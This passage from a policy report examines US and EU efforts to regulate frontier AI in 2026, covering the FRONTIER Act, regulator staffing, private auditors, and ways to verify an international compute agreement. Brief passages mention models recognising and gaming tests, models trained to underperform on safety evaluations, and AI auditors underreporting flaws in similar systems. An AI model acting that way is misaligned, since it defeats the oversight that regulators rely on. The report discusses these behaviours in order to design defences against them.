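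Thune was more open to a law than Trump was. He told reporters that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026), published on 14 September. Nine days later he said the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). But Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was outside the talks and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. In October she published her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

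Anthropic had also been circulating a draft bill to lawmakers, which *Politico* published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that suits its business, and a Congress with few experts of its own may find it hard to tell when a proposal does this.

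### After the midterm elections

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises AI companies to prepare for more congressional investigations. Public opinion favours some kind of action. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Almost anyone can agree to "guardrails", so the 91% figure is weak evidence of support for a particular bill.

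None of the proposals had become law by early December. Bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new majority can bring them to a vote much more easily than it could when it was in the minority, but Trump can still veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes.

Some members want to organise Congress better before it legislates. Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed a joint committee of both chambers and both parties, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. Slotkin (2026) describes a committee with full power to pass laws and oversee the industry. The full House and Senate would still have to vote, but a single committee could write a bill without others competing over it. FRONTIER alone went to two House committees. Another senator has proposed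 a select committee, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are starting an AI safety caucus, which can build support for a bill but has no formal power over it.

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) argues for a commission of public and private experts, like the one Congress created after the 11 September attacks. That commission reported about 20 months after it was created. One created in January 2027 and working at the same pace would report in September 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think AI will probably have overtaken the best human researchers at AI research by then. Baird would also require some measures immediately, including independent reviewers inside AI companies, and a commission seems sensible only if that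 happens.

Slotkin also wants an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centres and selling powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Opponents say a pause would stifle innovation and help China. None of the five proposals in the table would impose a pause on the whole industry.

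### What Anthropic's delay was worth

On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

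In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay. Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only 2 to 3 days later, about 5% to 7% of the length of the delay. The effect is probably small because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, so it can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Its competitors also had no duty to wait.

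The project's August model badly underestimated how much AI was speeding up research, so its estimates may be well off. Even if the true effect were ten times as large as estimated, the delay would be at most a month. But the length of the delay is a poor measure of its security benefit. The delay could be worthwhile if Anthropic used it to put security in place before training the AI model, because no one can steal the model before it exists.

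Amodei has said he would be open to a verifiable pause on advanced AI if it were global and included China, but he thinks that is unlikely. He would rather have democracies regulate the pace of their own companies and use chip controls to slow China.

### Quick companies and a slow Congress

OpenAI paused training within weeks of the breach, while Congress passed no AI safety law in four and a half months. This difference doesn't by itself show that companies can govern AI and Congress can't. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress took 69 days to create an airport security agency. The president and the companies signed a voluntary accord 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

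But a company can pause by telling its own staff to stop, whereas a law has to bind people who disagree with it. The companies' pauses were also short, covered only their own work, and ended when they chose. Their employees wrote in July that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone, and Anthropic's delay is consistent with that. The companies did best at fixing their own test environments.

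The case that a federal law became much more likely is stronger. In June, the leading House draft would have suspended state laws for three years. By November, members of both parties were proposing federal emergency powers over dangerous models that would leave states free to go further. The Senate's Republican leader had accepted that the threats were real, and the party more eager to regulate had won both chambers. Amodei expected the next few months to be an intense time for AI legislation. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, replied that Congress would never act against technology companies, because they fund politicians and write their own regulations.

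Massie may be too pessimistic about a law on reporting and audits, which the largest developers have already partly accepted. Trump's opposition is a bigger obstacle to a law that would let officials stop a training run. Even a successful bill might be slow. If Congress took up a new version of FRONTIER in January 2027 and took nearly nine months to pass it, as California did with SB 53, the law's main rules would be due 180 days later, around the end of March 2028. Licensed verifiers could start only after that. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive before then.

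The case also tests the response to warnings more than the response to disaster. The breach caused nothing like the deaths of 2001, and politicians could reasonably disagree about how serious it was. A catastrophe might have produced a law in weeks, perhaps a bad one. The election also makes the breach's effect hard to isolate. The August recess began soon after the disclosure and a campaign followed, so Congress had little time to legislate. The Democrats' victory then improved the prospects of a law, for reasons that may have had little to do with AI. If OpenAI had disclosed the same breach in the first weeks of a new Congress, under a president who favoured regulation, events could have gone very differently.

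## The powers, people and money a regulator needs

If one of the federal bills passes, someone will have to carry it out. Under the FRONTIER Act, an urgent warning about a model would go to the commerce secretary, whose AI testing centre has about $15 million a year. Until Congress grants new powers, the government has to make do with laws written for other purposes.

### How far existing American law stretches

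The Institute for Law & AI surveyed those laws in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo written while Biden's reporting order was in force. The institute concluded that the government would need a new statute to track and license AI chips, the training of frontier models and their release, though several existing laws could each authorize part of this.

| Law | What the government might do with it | Main limit |
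|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Demand information; shield approved agreements between companies from antitrust suits; hire experts outside civil service rules | Governments have mostly used its information power for one-off surveys |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Decide who gets scarce chips; make companies put other work first | No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War |
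| Defense Production Act, Title III | Attach conditions to subsidies and purchases | Reaches only companies that take the money |
| Export controls | License exports of chips and some software | Generally don't cover software already published |

The memo also rates emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law as promising, though none would amount to a full licensing system.

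Biden's order relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act. Critics objected that the act was about production, not restriction. The memo calls that objection weak but acknowledges that making companies report indefinitely in peacetime was unusual. Congress also has to renew the act every few years.

To slow a developer down, a regulator would need more than the power to gather information. On a broad reading of Title I, the government could reserve scarce chips for companies that met its safety conditions and order the rest to put other work ahead of dangerous models. The memo calls this use unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used Title I to speed up production of masks and ventilators, and did not use it to block production.

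The forecasters behind AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) seem to disagree. They think Washington could already make companies slow frontier development with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time". They describe four rules, from the crudest to the most refined:

- Companies spend all their computing power on serving customers with existing models, which amounts to a pause.
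- They spend at least 70% on customers, and perhaps 25% on safety research that they publish.
- They do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- They keep their estimated risk of causing a catastrophe below a limit, with outside assessors making the estimates.

The post says little about legal authority. It mentions the Defense Production Act once, as a possible way to restrict the supply of computing power. It also concedes that some of the proposals, and an agency that could compel audits, may need action by Congress.

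The two organisations mostly answer different questions. The lawyers considered what the law allows and what a president would probably try, while the forecasters considered whether companies could obey an order and whether auditors could check that they had. They disagree only if the forecasters mean that a president could lawfully order the pause today, because the best available legal basis is a law that Congress wrote to speed up factories.

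A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project post thought the courts would reject such an order. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the main emergency economic statute does not authorise tariffs, and the reader expected judges to be just as sceptical of a novel use of the Defense Production Act. The reader also expected any rule to spend 12 to 24 months in public consultation. That estimate is too pessimistic, because rules made under the act are exempt from the usual procedure. The act normally requires 30 days for comments, and officials can waive that requirement in an emergency.

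A short pause under existing law looks possible, mainly because companies might obey without suing. They already tolerate the unpublished framework that Conner calls de facto licensing. A system meant to last for years would need a statute, because a company with enough at stake would eventually sue.

The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand information and access to models. Under Article 101, refusing either carries the same maximum fine as breaking the Act's main rules. A company with something serious to hide might still prefer a fine to disclosure, unless the office also threatened to take its model off the market.

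### What today's AI agencies have

The table compares three AI bodies with three older regulators. The figures for the older ones are rounded and date from the mid-2020s.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 | £66 million | None over companies, which cooperate voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | About 33, estimated from its budget | $15 million | None over companies |
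| EU AI Office | More than 140, with 71 in its two enforcement units | €46.5 million at its launch | Demand information and access, fine companies, restrict models |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2,800 | $950 million | License reactors and shut them down |
| US Federal Aviation Administration, safety staff only | 7,500 | $1.8 billion | Certify aircraft and ground them |
| IAEA safeguards | 850 | €160 million, plus donations | Inspect sites under agreements with states |

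Britain's AI Security Institute has the strongest technical capacity of the AI bodies. It reports more than 100 technical staff, and it also has policy and operations teams. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the government's total backing at £360 million.

CAISI has much less money. A letter from US House members (2026) puts its last appropriation at $10 million, out of $1.85 billion for its parent agency. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan, which brings the yearly total to $15 million. It estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do all of it. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on CAISI as Britain spends on its counterpart, CAISI would get $850 million.

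The White House asked for $27 million for CAISI for the 2027 financial year, before the hacking abilities of the latest models became clear. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told Congress that CAISI could benefit from more resources, FedScoop reported in January. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, although Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately. Politicians in both parties seem willing to pay for testing, but they disagree much more about what officials should be able to do with the results.

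Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that just over 40 of the office's staff work in the safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models. Most of the staff do other work, such as promoting European AI. Other counts for the safety unit from 2026 are 36, in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026), and 38, in the headline of McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). The table's figure of 71 also includes staff in the unit for regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* says the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027.

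The office has had trouble hiring for some time. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. With no departures, that would have brought the total to about 160, but in 2026 the Commission still put the number at "more than 140". Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced an appointment to what seems to be the same post only in the summer of 2026. In November 2025 the office also wanted 53 more people just to take on duties that the Digital Omnibus would move to Brussels, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

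### How Britain built a testing institute in about a year

The British government announced an AI taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, and technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair that June. At first the taskforce had almost no AI researchers. In November, Rishi Sunak made it a permanent institute at the Bletchley summit. By February 2024, ten months after the taskforce was announced, the institute said it had begun testing models before their release. It published its first results that May, covering five models it didn't name.

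The institute kept getting faster, and in April 2026 it published its findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos six days after the company announced the model. The Star reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and recently took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

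Several things made this possible. The prime minister backed the project personally, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him in Downing Street how fast AI was advancing. The government already had the money and needed no new law. The institute could recruit from AI companies and intelligence agencies, and offered researchers interesting work with unusual access.

The lack of a law also lets companies decide what the AI Security Institute sees, and in the spring of 2024 some had still not let it test models before release. The institute writes that companies give it "privileged access to their development approaches", but The Star reports that its researchers don't receive information about how top models are trained. Both could be true if companies share some of their methods and withhold the most valuable ones. Ten months is a fair estimate of how long a rich country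 needs to start testing models with the companies' consent, but a regulator that had to overrule them would need longer.

### How many EU countries named their regulators late

The AI Act required each of the 27 member states to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. Market surveillance authorities check AI systems already on sale, and notifying authorities approve the private bodies that assess some systems before sale. A week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most countries behind schedule. A month after the deadline, only seven of the 27 appeared on the Commission's official list, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025).

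*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found only one more country on the Commission's list of contact points by March 2026. The Future of Life Institute uses a stricter test, whether a country has designated both kinds of authority. In June 2026, nine countries had designated both, 12 had partly done so or had a law pending, and six had named none. Spain founded an AI agency in 2023 but is among the 12 because it had not yet named its notifying authority.

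Most countries were giving the new duties to existing bodies, so building new agencies explains little of the delay. Ireland, for example, appointed 15 existing bodies. But many countries needed a national law first, and ministries had to agree on which body would get the job. Poland's lower house passed its law in June 2026, ten months late. The AI Office supervises frontier models, not these authorities, so the delay matters more for overseeing hiring software than for reducing catastrophic risk. Still, it shows that just choosing a regulator can take a government more than a year.

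### How many people a frontier regulator would need

A regulator that dealt only with frontier developers could be fairly small. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that there are few such companies, so a government can oversee them without greatly expanding its own abilities. Ball also argues that rules should apply to these companies as a whole instead of to particular models, because developers update their models almost every week.

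The following estimate is for a national regulator covering six developers. It leaves out smaller companies, chip tracking and inspections abroad.

| Job | Low case | Posts | High case | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | 2 at each developer | 12 | 8 at each developer | 48 |
| Testers | 2 models per developer a year, 6 weeks of one person's work per danger | 14 | 6 models per developer a year, 12 weeks per danger | 80 |
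| Lawyers | 1 per developer, plus 2 | 8 | 4 per developer, plus 6 | 30 |
| Incident staff | 1 on duty at all times | 5 | 4 on duty at all times | 20 |
| Managers and support | 1 for every 10 others | 4 | 1 for every 6 others | 30 |
| Total | | 43 | | 208 |
| Yearly cost | | $20 million | | $94 million |

American nuclear power stations usually have at least two resident inspectors. With eight inspectors at an AI company, the regulator could assign two each to training runs, security, the company's internal use of its models, and its use of computing power.

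The testers check each model for the four dangers in the Commission's guidance, which The Next Web lists as biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. In the low case, they test 12 models a year and spend six weeks on each danger in each model, for a total of 288 weeks of work. That would take seven testers working 44 weeks a year, plus seven more people to develop new tests. The high case, which also covers important models that a company uses only internally, comes to 1,728 weeks of work, or 40 testers plus 40 people to develop tests.

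The extra lawyers write rules and handle appeals. Staffing one incident post round the clock takes five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person can cover about 34 after holidays and training. The costs and the ratios for managers and support staff come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Each employee costs about $350,000 a year in pay, benefits and facilities. The think tank adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the new total for contractors and 8% of it for computing. The same formula gives the earlier table's figure of 33 people for CAISI's $15 million.

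The number of testers varies most between the two cases, and it depends on the weakest assumption, because nobody knows how many weeks of testing a dangerous model needs. The high case has 35 people per developer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 50 per power station site, although it also regulates areas such as medical isotopes and nuclear waste.

Money would be the easiest part. If inspectors and testers in the high case cost $1 million each instead of $350,000, the total would rise to about $200 million, roughly a fifth of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. That commission recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates. If six frontier developers split the original $94 million the same way, each would pay about $16 million, a very small expense for them.

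Hiring would take longer. The British institute has added about 35 people a year on average, and the AI Office's safety unit about 20. At the British pace, a regulator that started with no staff in January 2027 would be fully staffed in spring 2028 in the low case and at the end of 2032 in the high case. At the European pace, it would be fully staffed in early 2029 in the low case and in 2037 in the high case. Both bodies had limited budgets, so a regulator with more money could probably grow faster. Congress could also turn CAISI into the regulator, which would supply about three-quarters of the low case's headcount on the first day, though few of those people would be inspectors or lawyers. In August the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave median dates for the Automated Coder that ranged from 2027 to 2030, and they have since moved their forecasts earlier. A new regulator might well have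 to start work understaffed.

### What holds regulators back

Governments can't match what AI companies pay. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the British institute earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay. If staff stayed three years on average, the high case would need about 70 recruits a year just to replace those who left. The Institute for Progress bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200 and wants CAISI to use special pay rules for its most senior researchers. The Defense Production Act also lets agencies hire some people outside the normal civil service at higher salaries.

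Security clearances further limit whom a regulator can hire. A regulator needs cleared staff to read intelligence about foreign AI projects or to test whether a model could help with weapons. In the United States, the most thorough background checks can take most of a year, and agencies can rarely clear foreign citizens, who make up a large share of AI researchers. An American, Xander Davies, leads the British institute's red team, the group that attacks models to find their weaknesses. A US agency would find it much harder to hire a British researcher for the same job. A regulator could begin the checks early or keep classified work in a separate team, but that team might see warnings it couldn't share with the inspectors.

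Testing takes much less computing power than training, but the best models do better when they can calculate for longer, so a test that uses too little computing power may understate what a model can do. The British institute has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Under the Institute for Progress formula, a fully funded CAISI would spend only about $6 million a year on computing. It could ask developers to run its tests on their own machines, but the developers would then learn what the tests were.

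Even agencies with a clear need have had trouble getting access to unreleased models. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power grids and other vital systems, still couldn't use Mythos weeks after its release to selected organisations. The AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that the EU learned about OpenAI's July breach from "a corporate blog". The Commission has been able to compel access since August 2026, but officials can only ask for a model if they know it exists. The Act's research exemption may also put a breach during testing, like the one in July, outside their powers.

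Better access is of limited use without better tests. Bengio and colleagues write that models have become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Finding out whether somebody has hidden a harmful instruction in a model is an open research problem. Even for an ordinary test, staff may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to work out whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty.

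AI regulation is far behind aviation regulation in measuring risk. The Federal Aviation Administration can require that a catastrophic failure be expected no more than once in a billion flight hours, because engineers can estimate the failure rates of parts and combine them. The AI Futures Project gives a risk limit of about 1% a month for each AI company as an example, but stresses that this is enormous. It is unclear how an inspector would tell whether a company's monthly risk was 1% or 3%.

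A government that is short of experts could choose rules that need fewer of them. It could use records and measurements to check that a company uses 70% of its computing power to serve customers. To judge whether the company's next model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, it would need some of the best researchers in the world, and they might disagree. The simpler rule would be cruder, because it would slow safe and dangerous research alike, but that may be acceptable for the first few years.

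### Private auditors

Governments could also get private organisations to do much of the checking. They would then have to guard against capture, in which the people who oversee an industry come to serve its interests.

Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The bodies could try different standards, and the government could authorise new bodies as AI changed. The proposal could also save years, because private auditors can pay more than a civil service and hire faster.

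Competition between certifiers could also lower standards, since developers would prefer the least demanding one. Ball recognises this danger and includes safeguards against it. But joining is voluntary, so the most reckless company could stay out and accept the risk of being sued. If it joined a lax scheme instead, its victims would lose some of their right to sue.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors get their work strongly affects how honestly they report. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Working with the state regulator, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed this for half of a sample of factories. They assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, and the regulator rechecked some of the readings. In results published in 2013, these auditors were about 80% less likely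 to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

A government could copy most of this for AI by charging developers a fee and choosing their auditors itself. Rechecking the auditors' work would be harder, because two honest experts can reach different conclusions about the same model. Chimney smoke is easier to recheck because a second inspector can measure it again. However the government assigned the auditors, they would also soon get to know the companies' staff, because there are only six developers.

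Auditors also need a legal right of access to the companies they audit. METR, which has had some of the deepest outside access to a frontier developer, works at Anthropic with the company's permission. Such an arrangement may work well until an auditor finds something serious. Readers of the AI Futures Project post pointed out that a company can withdraw permission just when an audit becomes inconvenient, whereas bank examiners have a statutory right of entry. The FRONTIER Act would give its licensed verifiers a similar right at the largest developers.

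### Staff on loan from industry

Secondments would give a regulator people who already know how frontier companies work. The Defense Production Act allows the president to set up a reserve of outside experts for national emergencies. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the reserve had no active units and had been poorly funded and managed since the Cold War. Reviving it would be quicker than persuading Congress to raise salaries, and the reservists could get their security clearances before an emergency.

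A researcher who expects to return to OpenAI in a year may not want to recommend a large fine against it, and may own shares that would lose value if it were fined. Hogarth addressed this conflict by selling his stake in Anthropic after joining the British institute. He called the sale "expensive", as the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. If a regulator required all its staff to sell such shares, some of the most knowledgeable candidates would refuse to join, but without that rule, it would have inspectors who could gain or lose a lot of money through their own decisions.

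A blind trust wouldn't help much as long as the inspector knew what was in it. Secondees could more safely design tests, train permanent staff or work on incidents at companies where they had no stake. They shouldn't inspect their own employer, but there are so few developers that they would often have to inspect its closest rivals instead. Permanent inspectors can also grow too friendly with a company they see every day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits its resident inspectors to seven years at a site. Since frontier developers change faster than power stations, an AI regulator might want to move its inspectors after two or three years.

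### AI tools for regulators

The shortage of testers would matter less if AI could do much of their work. An AI system could read all of a company's research records, which would take human inspectors far too long, and look for signs that somebody had trained a model to underperform on safety tests. The AI Futures Project adds that a regulator could wipe an AI auditor's memory after each inspection, so that it could examine trade secrets without carrying them to a competitor, an assurance human inspectors can't offer.

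If such tools halved the testing work in the high case, the regulator would need 161 people instead of 208. It would still need inspectors to question staff, lawyers to defend its decisions and somebody senior to decide whether to stop a model.

The best AI tools for inspection would probably come from the companies being inspected. A developer could raise its prices, withdraw a model or train it to play down certain findings. A model might also underreport problems in systems similar to itself, even if nobody intended it. A regulator could reduce these risks by using several developers' models, never relying on a company's own model for the final judgment on that company, and planting known violations to see which tools found them. It should also run the models on its own computers, so that a developer couldn't switch them off during an investigation. This work would take skilled staff,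 but fewer than reading every record by hand.

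## How long it would take to verify an international agreement

A government cannot fine a rival state for hiding something, the way a regulator can fine a company. Before it restricts its own companies, it will therefore want a way to check that the rival is doing the same.

If the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, each would need to know where the other's AI chips were, what the chips were doing, and whether the other had undeclared data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that inspectors may have to test the models themselves, for instance to confirm that a developer measured how much its model would help someone build a weapon.

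### Chip registries and the supply chain

A registry would list who owns each AI chip and where it is. New chips are fairly easy to register because few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 factories that produce the most advanced ones. Only three companies make the fast memory these chips use, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and a secret factory would be very hard to build.

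Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, but had located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

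Chips often pass through distributors and small resellers, and smugglers can forge export documents, so Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate checks on those documents as only slightly effective. They think random recalls would work better. An inspector would pick serial numbers from the registry, and the owners would have a day or two to send those chips to the nearest embassy. The disruption should be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips, at a yearly rate of 0.45% in one fleet of about 1,000.

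### Location checks on chips

A chip can help to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message must have come from less than about 1,000 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down the area.

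Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and Nvidia is developing its own for newer chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers at most $12.5 million a year. The check works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, and a capable adversary might distort the timing or steal the key.

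Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location checks could be ready in about a year, while Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts location tracking through chip hardware in its lowest category of readiness, for measures without a working prototype. The H100 prototype suggests that this rating is too low for a simple version. The rest of the disagreement is mostly about who might cheat. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, which an imperfect check can do. Scher and Thiergart consider a government that has the chips and is willing to spend billions of dollars on deception.

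Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. Eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)), and a House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the last senator whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. By 9 December the House's final version of the defence bill included it, but Congress had not yet passed that bill (The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026)). Even with support from both parties, the Act has taken nearly 19 months to get this far, and the Commerce Department would still have to implement the requirement.

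Industry groups fought the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that Nvidia worries more about losing the trust of overseas customers. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, objects that the industry wants proof at global scale before the law applies, when only global deployment could provide that proof.

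The bill would not guarantee a reliable location check, because companies might be able to comply through inspections or their own written statements. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft postpones more intrusive controls until after a feasibility study. Nvidia went somewhat further on 30 November, when it said it would require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. That may help American export officials, but a treaty would need equipment that both sides trusted, and China would hardly accept Nvidia's word about where American chips are.

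### Inspecting data centres

Physical inspection needs the least new technology. Inspectors visit a declared data centre, compare a sample of its chips with the registry, and install cameras and controls at the entrances so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. START provides a precedent for the entrance controls.

Sampling keeps the work manageable. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, a check of 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of exposing at least one gap (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the building should hold 30,000 chips or 300,000. This assumes that inspectors can recognise a substitute. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling, and alleged that the scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of the missing machines. Inspectors can make substitution harder by having the machines switched on and using a chip's key to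 check its identity.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says inspection can be deployed now but takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Live video is cheaper, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it as less effective than a visit, partly because AI can now fake a video feed. An inspector who gives the staff unpredictable instructions is harder to fool.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

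An inspector can count 50,000 chips and still not know whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. The most practical solution for the next few years may be to slow the connections between the chips. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one full set of corrections is about 140 gigabytes, while a thousand-word answer to a customer is a few kilobytes.

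Scher and Thiergart would therefore divide chips into pods of about 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The pods could serve customers, but training a large model across them would be difficult, and inspectors could check the equipment without seeing any code. The limits on communication between pods would also hinder permitted work with images and video. Training methods that need less communication would make the limits less effective.

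An operator could instead keep a detailed record of its work. Inspectors would pick short stretches of a declared training run, repeat them on other computers, and check whether they got the same result. They would then add up the verified work and check whether the remaining computing time was enough for a violation. The record would have to be quite precise. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a data centre with 100,000 of them could hide a run of about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in an unexplained 5% of a year's work. Even an honest operator's record can be off by more than 5%, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run declared at 10²⁵ operations used 1.5 × 10²⁵.

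The repeated work would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak a model's code or parameters, which might be among a country's most closely guarded secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to rely less on trusted chips. A device would record digital fingerprints of everything that entered or left a data centre, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matched them.

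Another option is to enclose existing chips in a tamper-proof box with a small secure processor that could record or restrict what the chips do. But a monitor on declared chips can't rule out research or training in a secret data centre, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out.

### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which image-analysis software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

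The table compares this with how quickly each size of site could break an agreement, using the same 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Site | Satellite detection if nobody hides it | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Reliable | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 H100s | Mostly reliable | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 H100s | Poor | 1 month | 8 years |
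| 100 H100s | None | 9½ months | 79 years |

Satellites could therefore help verify a limit of 10²⁶, since a site too small for them to find would need most of a year or longer to reach it. They would be much less useful for a limit of 10²⁴, the strictest of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, which range up to 10²⁷. Algorithmic progress will lower any sensible limit, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks do.

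Electricity records have similar limits, because an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, as do many smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A state that tried to hide a site would also be more likely to succeed than the table implies. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is possible to conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though difficult at the upper end. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. Scher and Thiergart would still put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for buildings.

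### Interviews and whistleblowers

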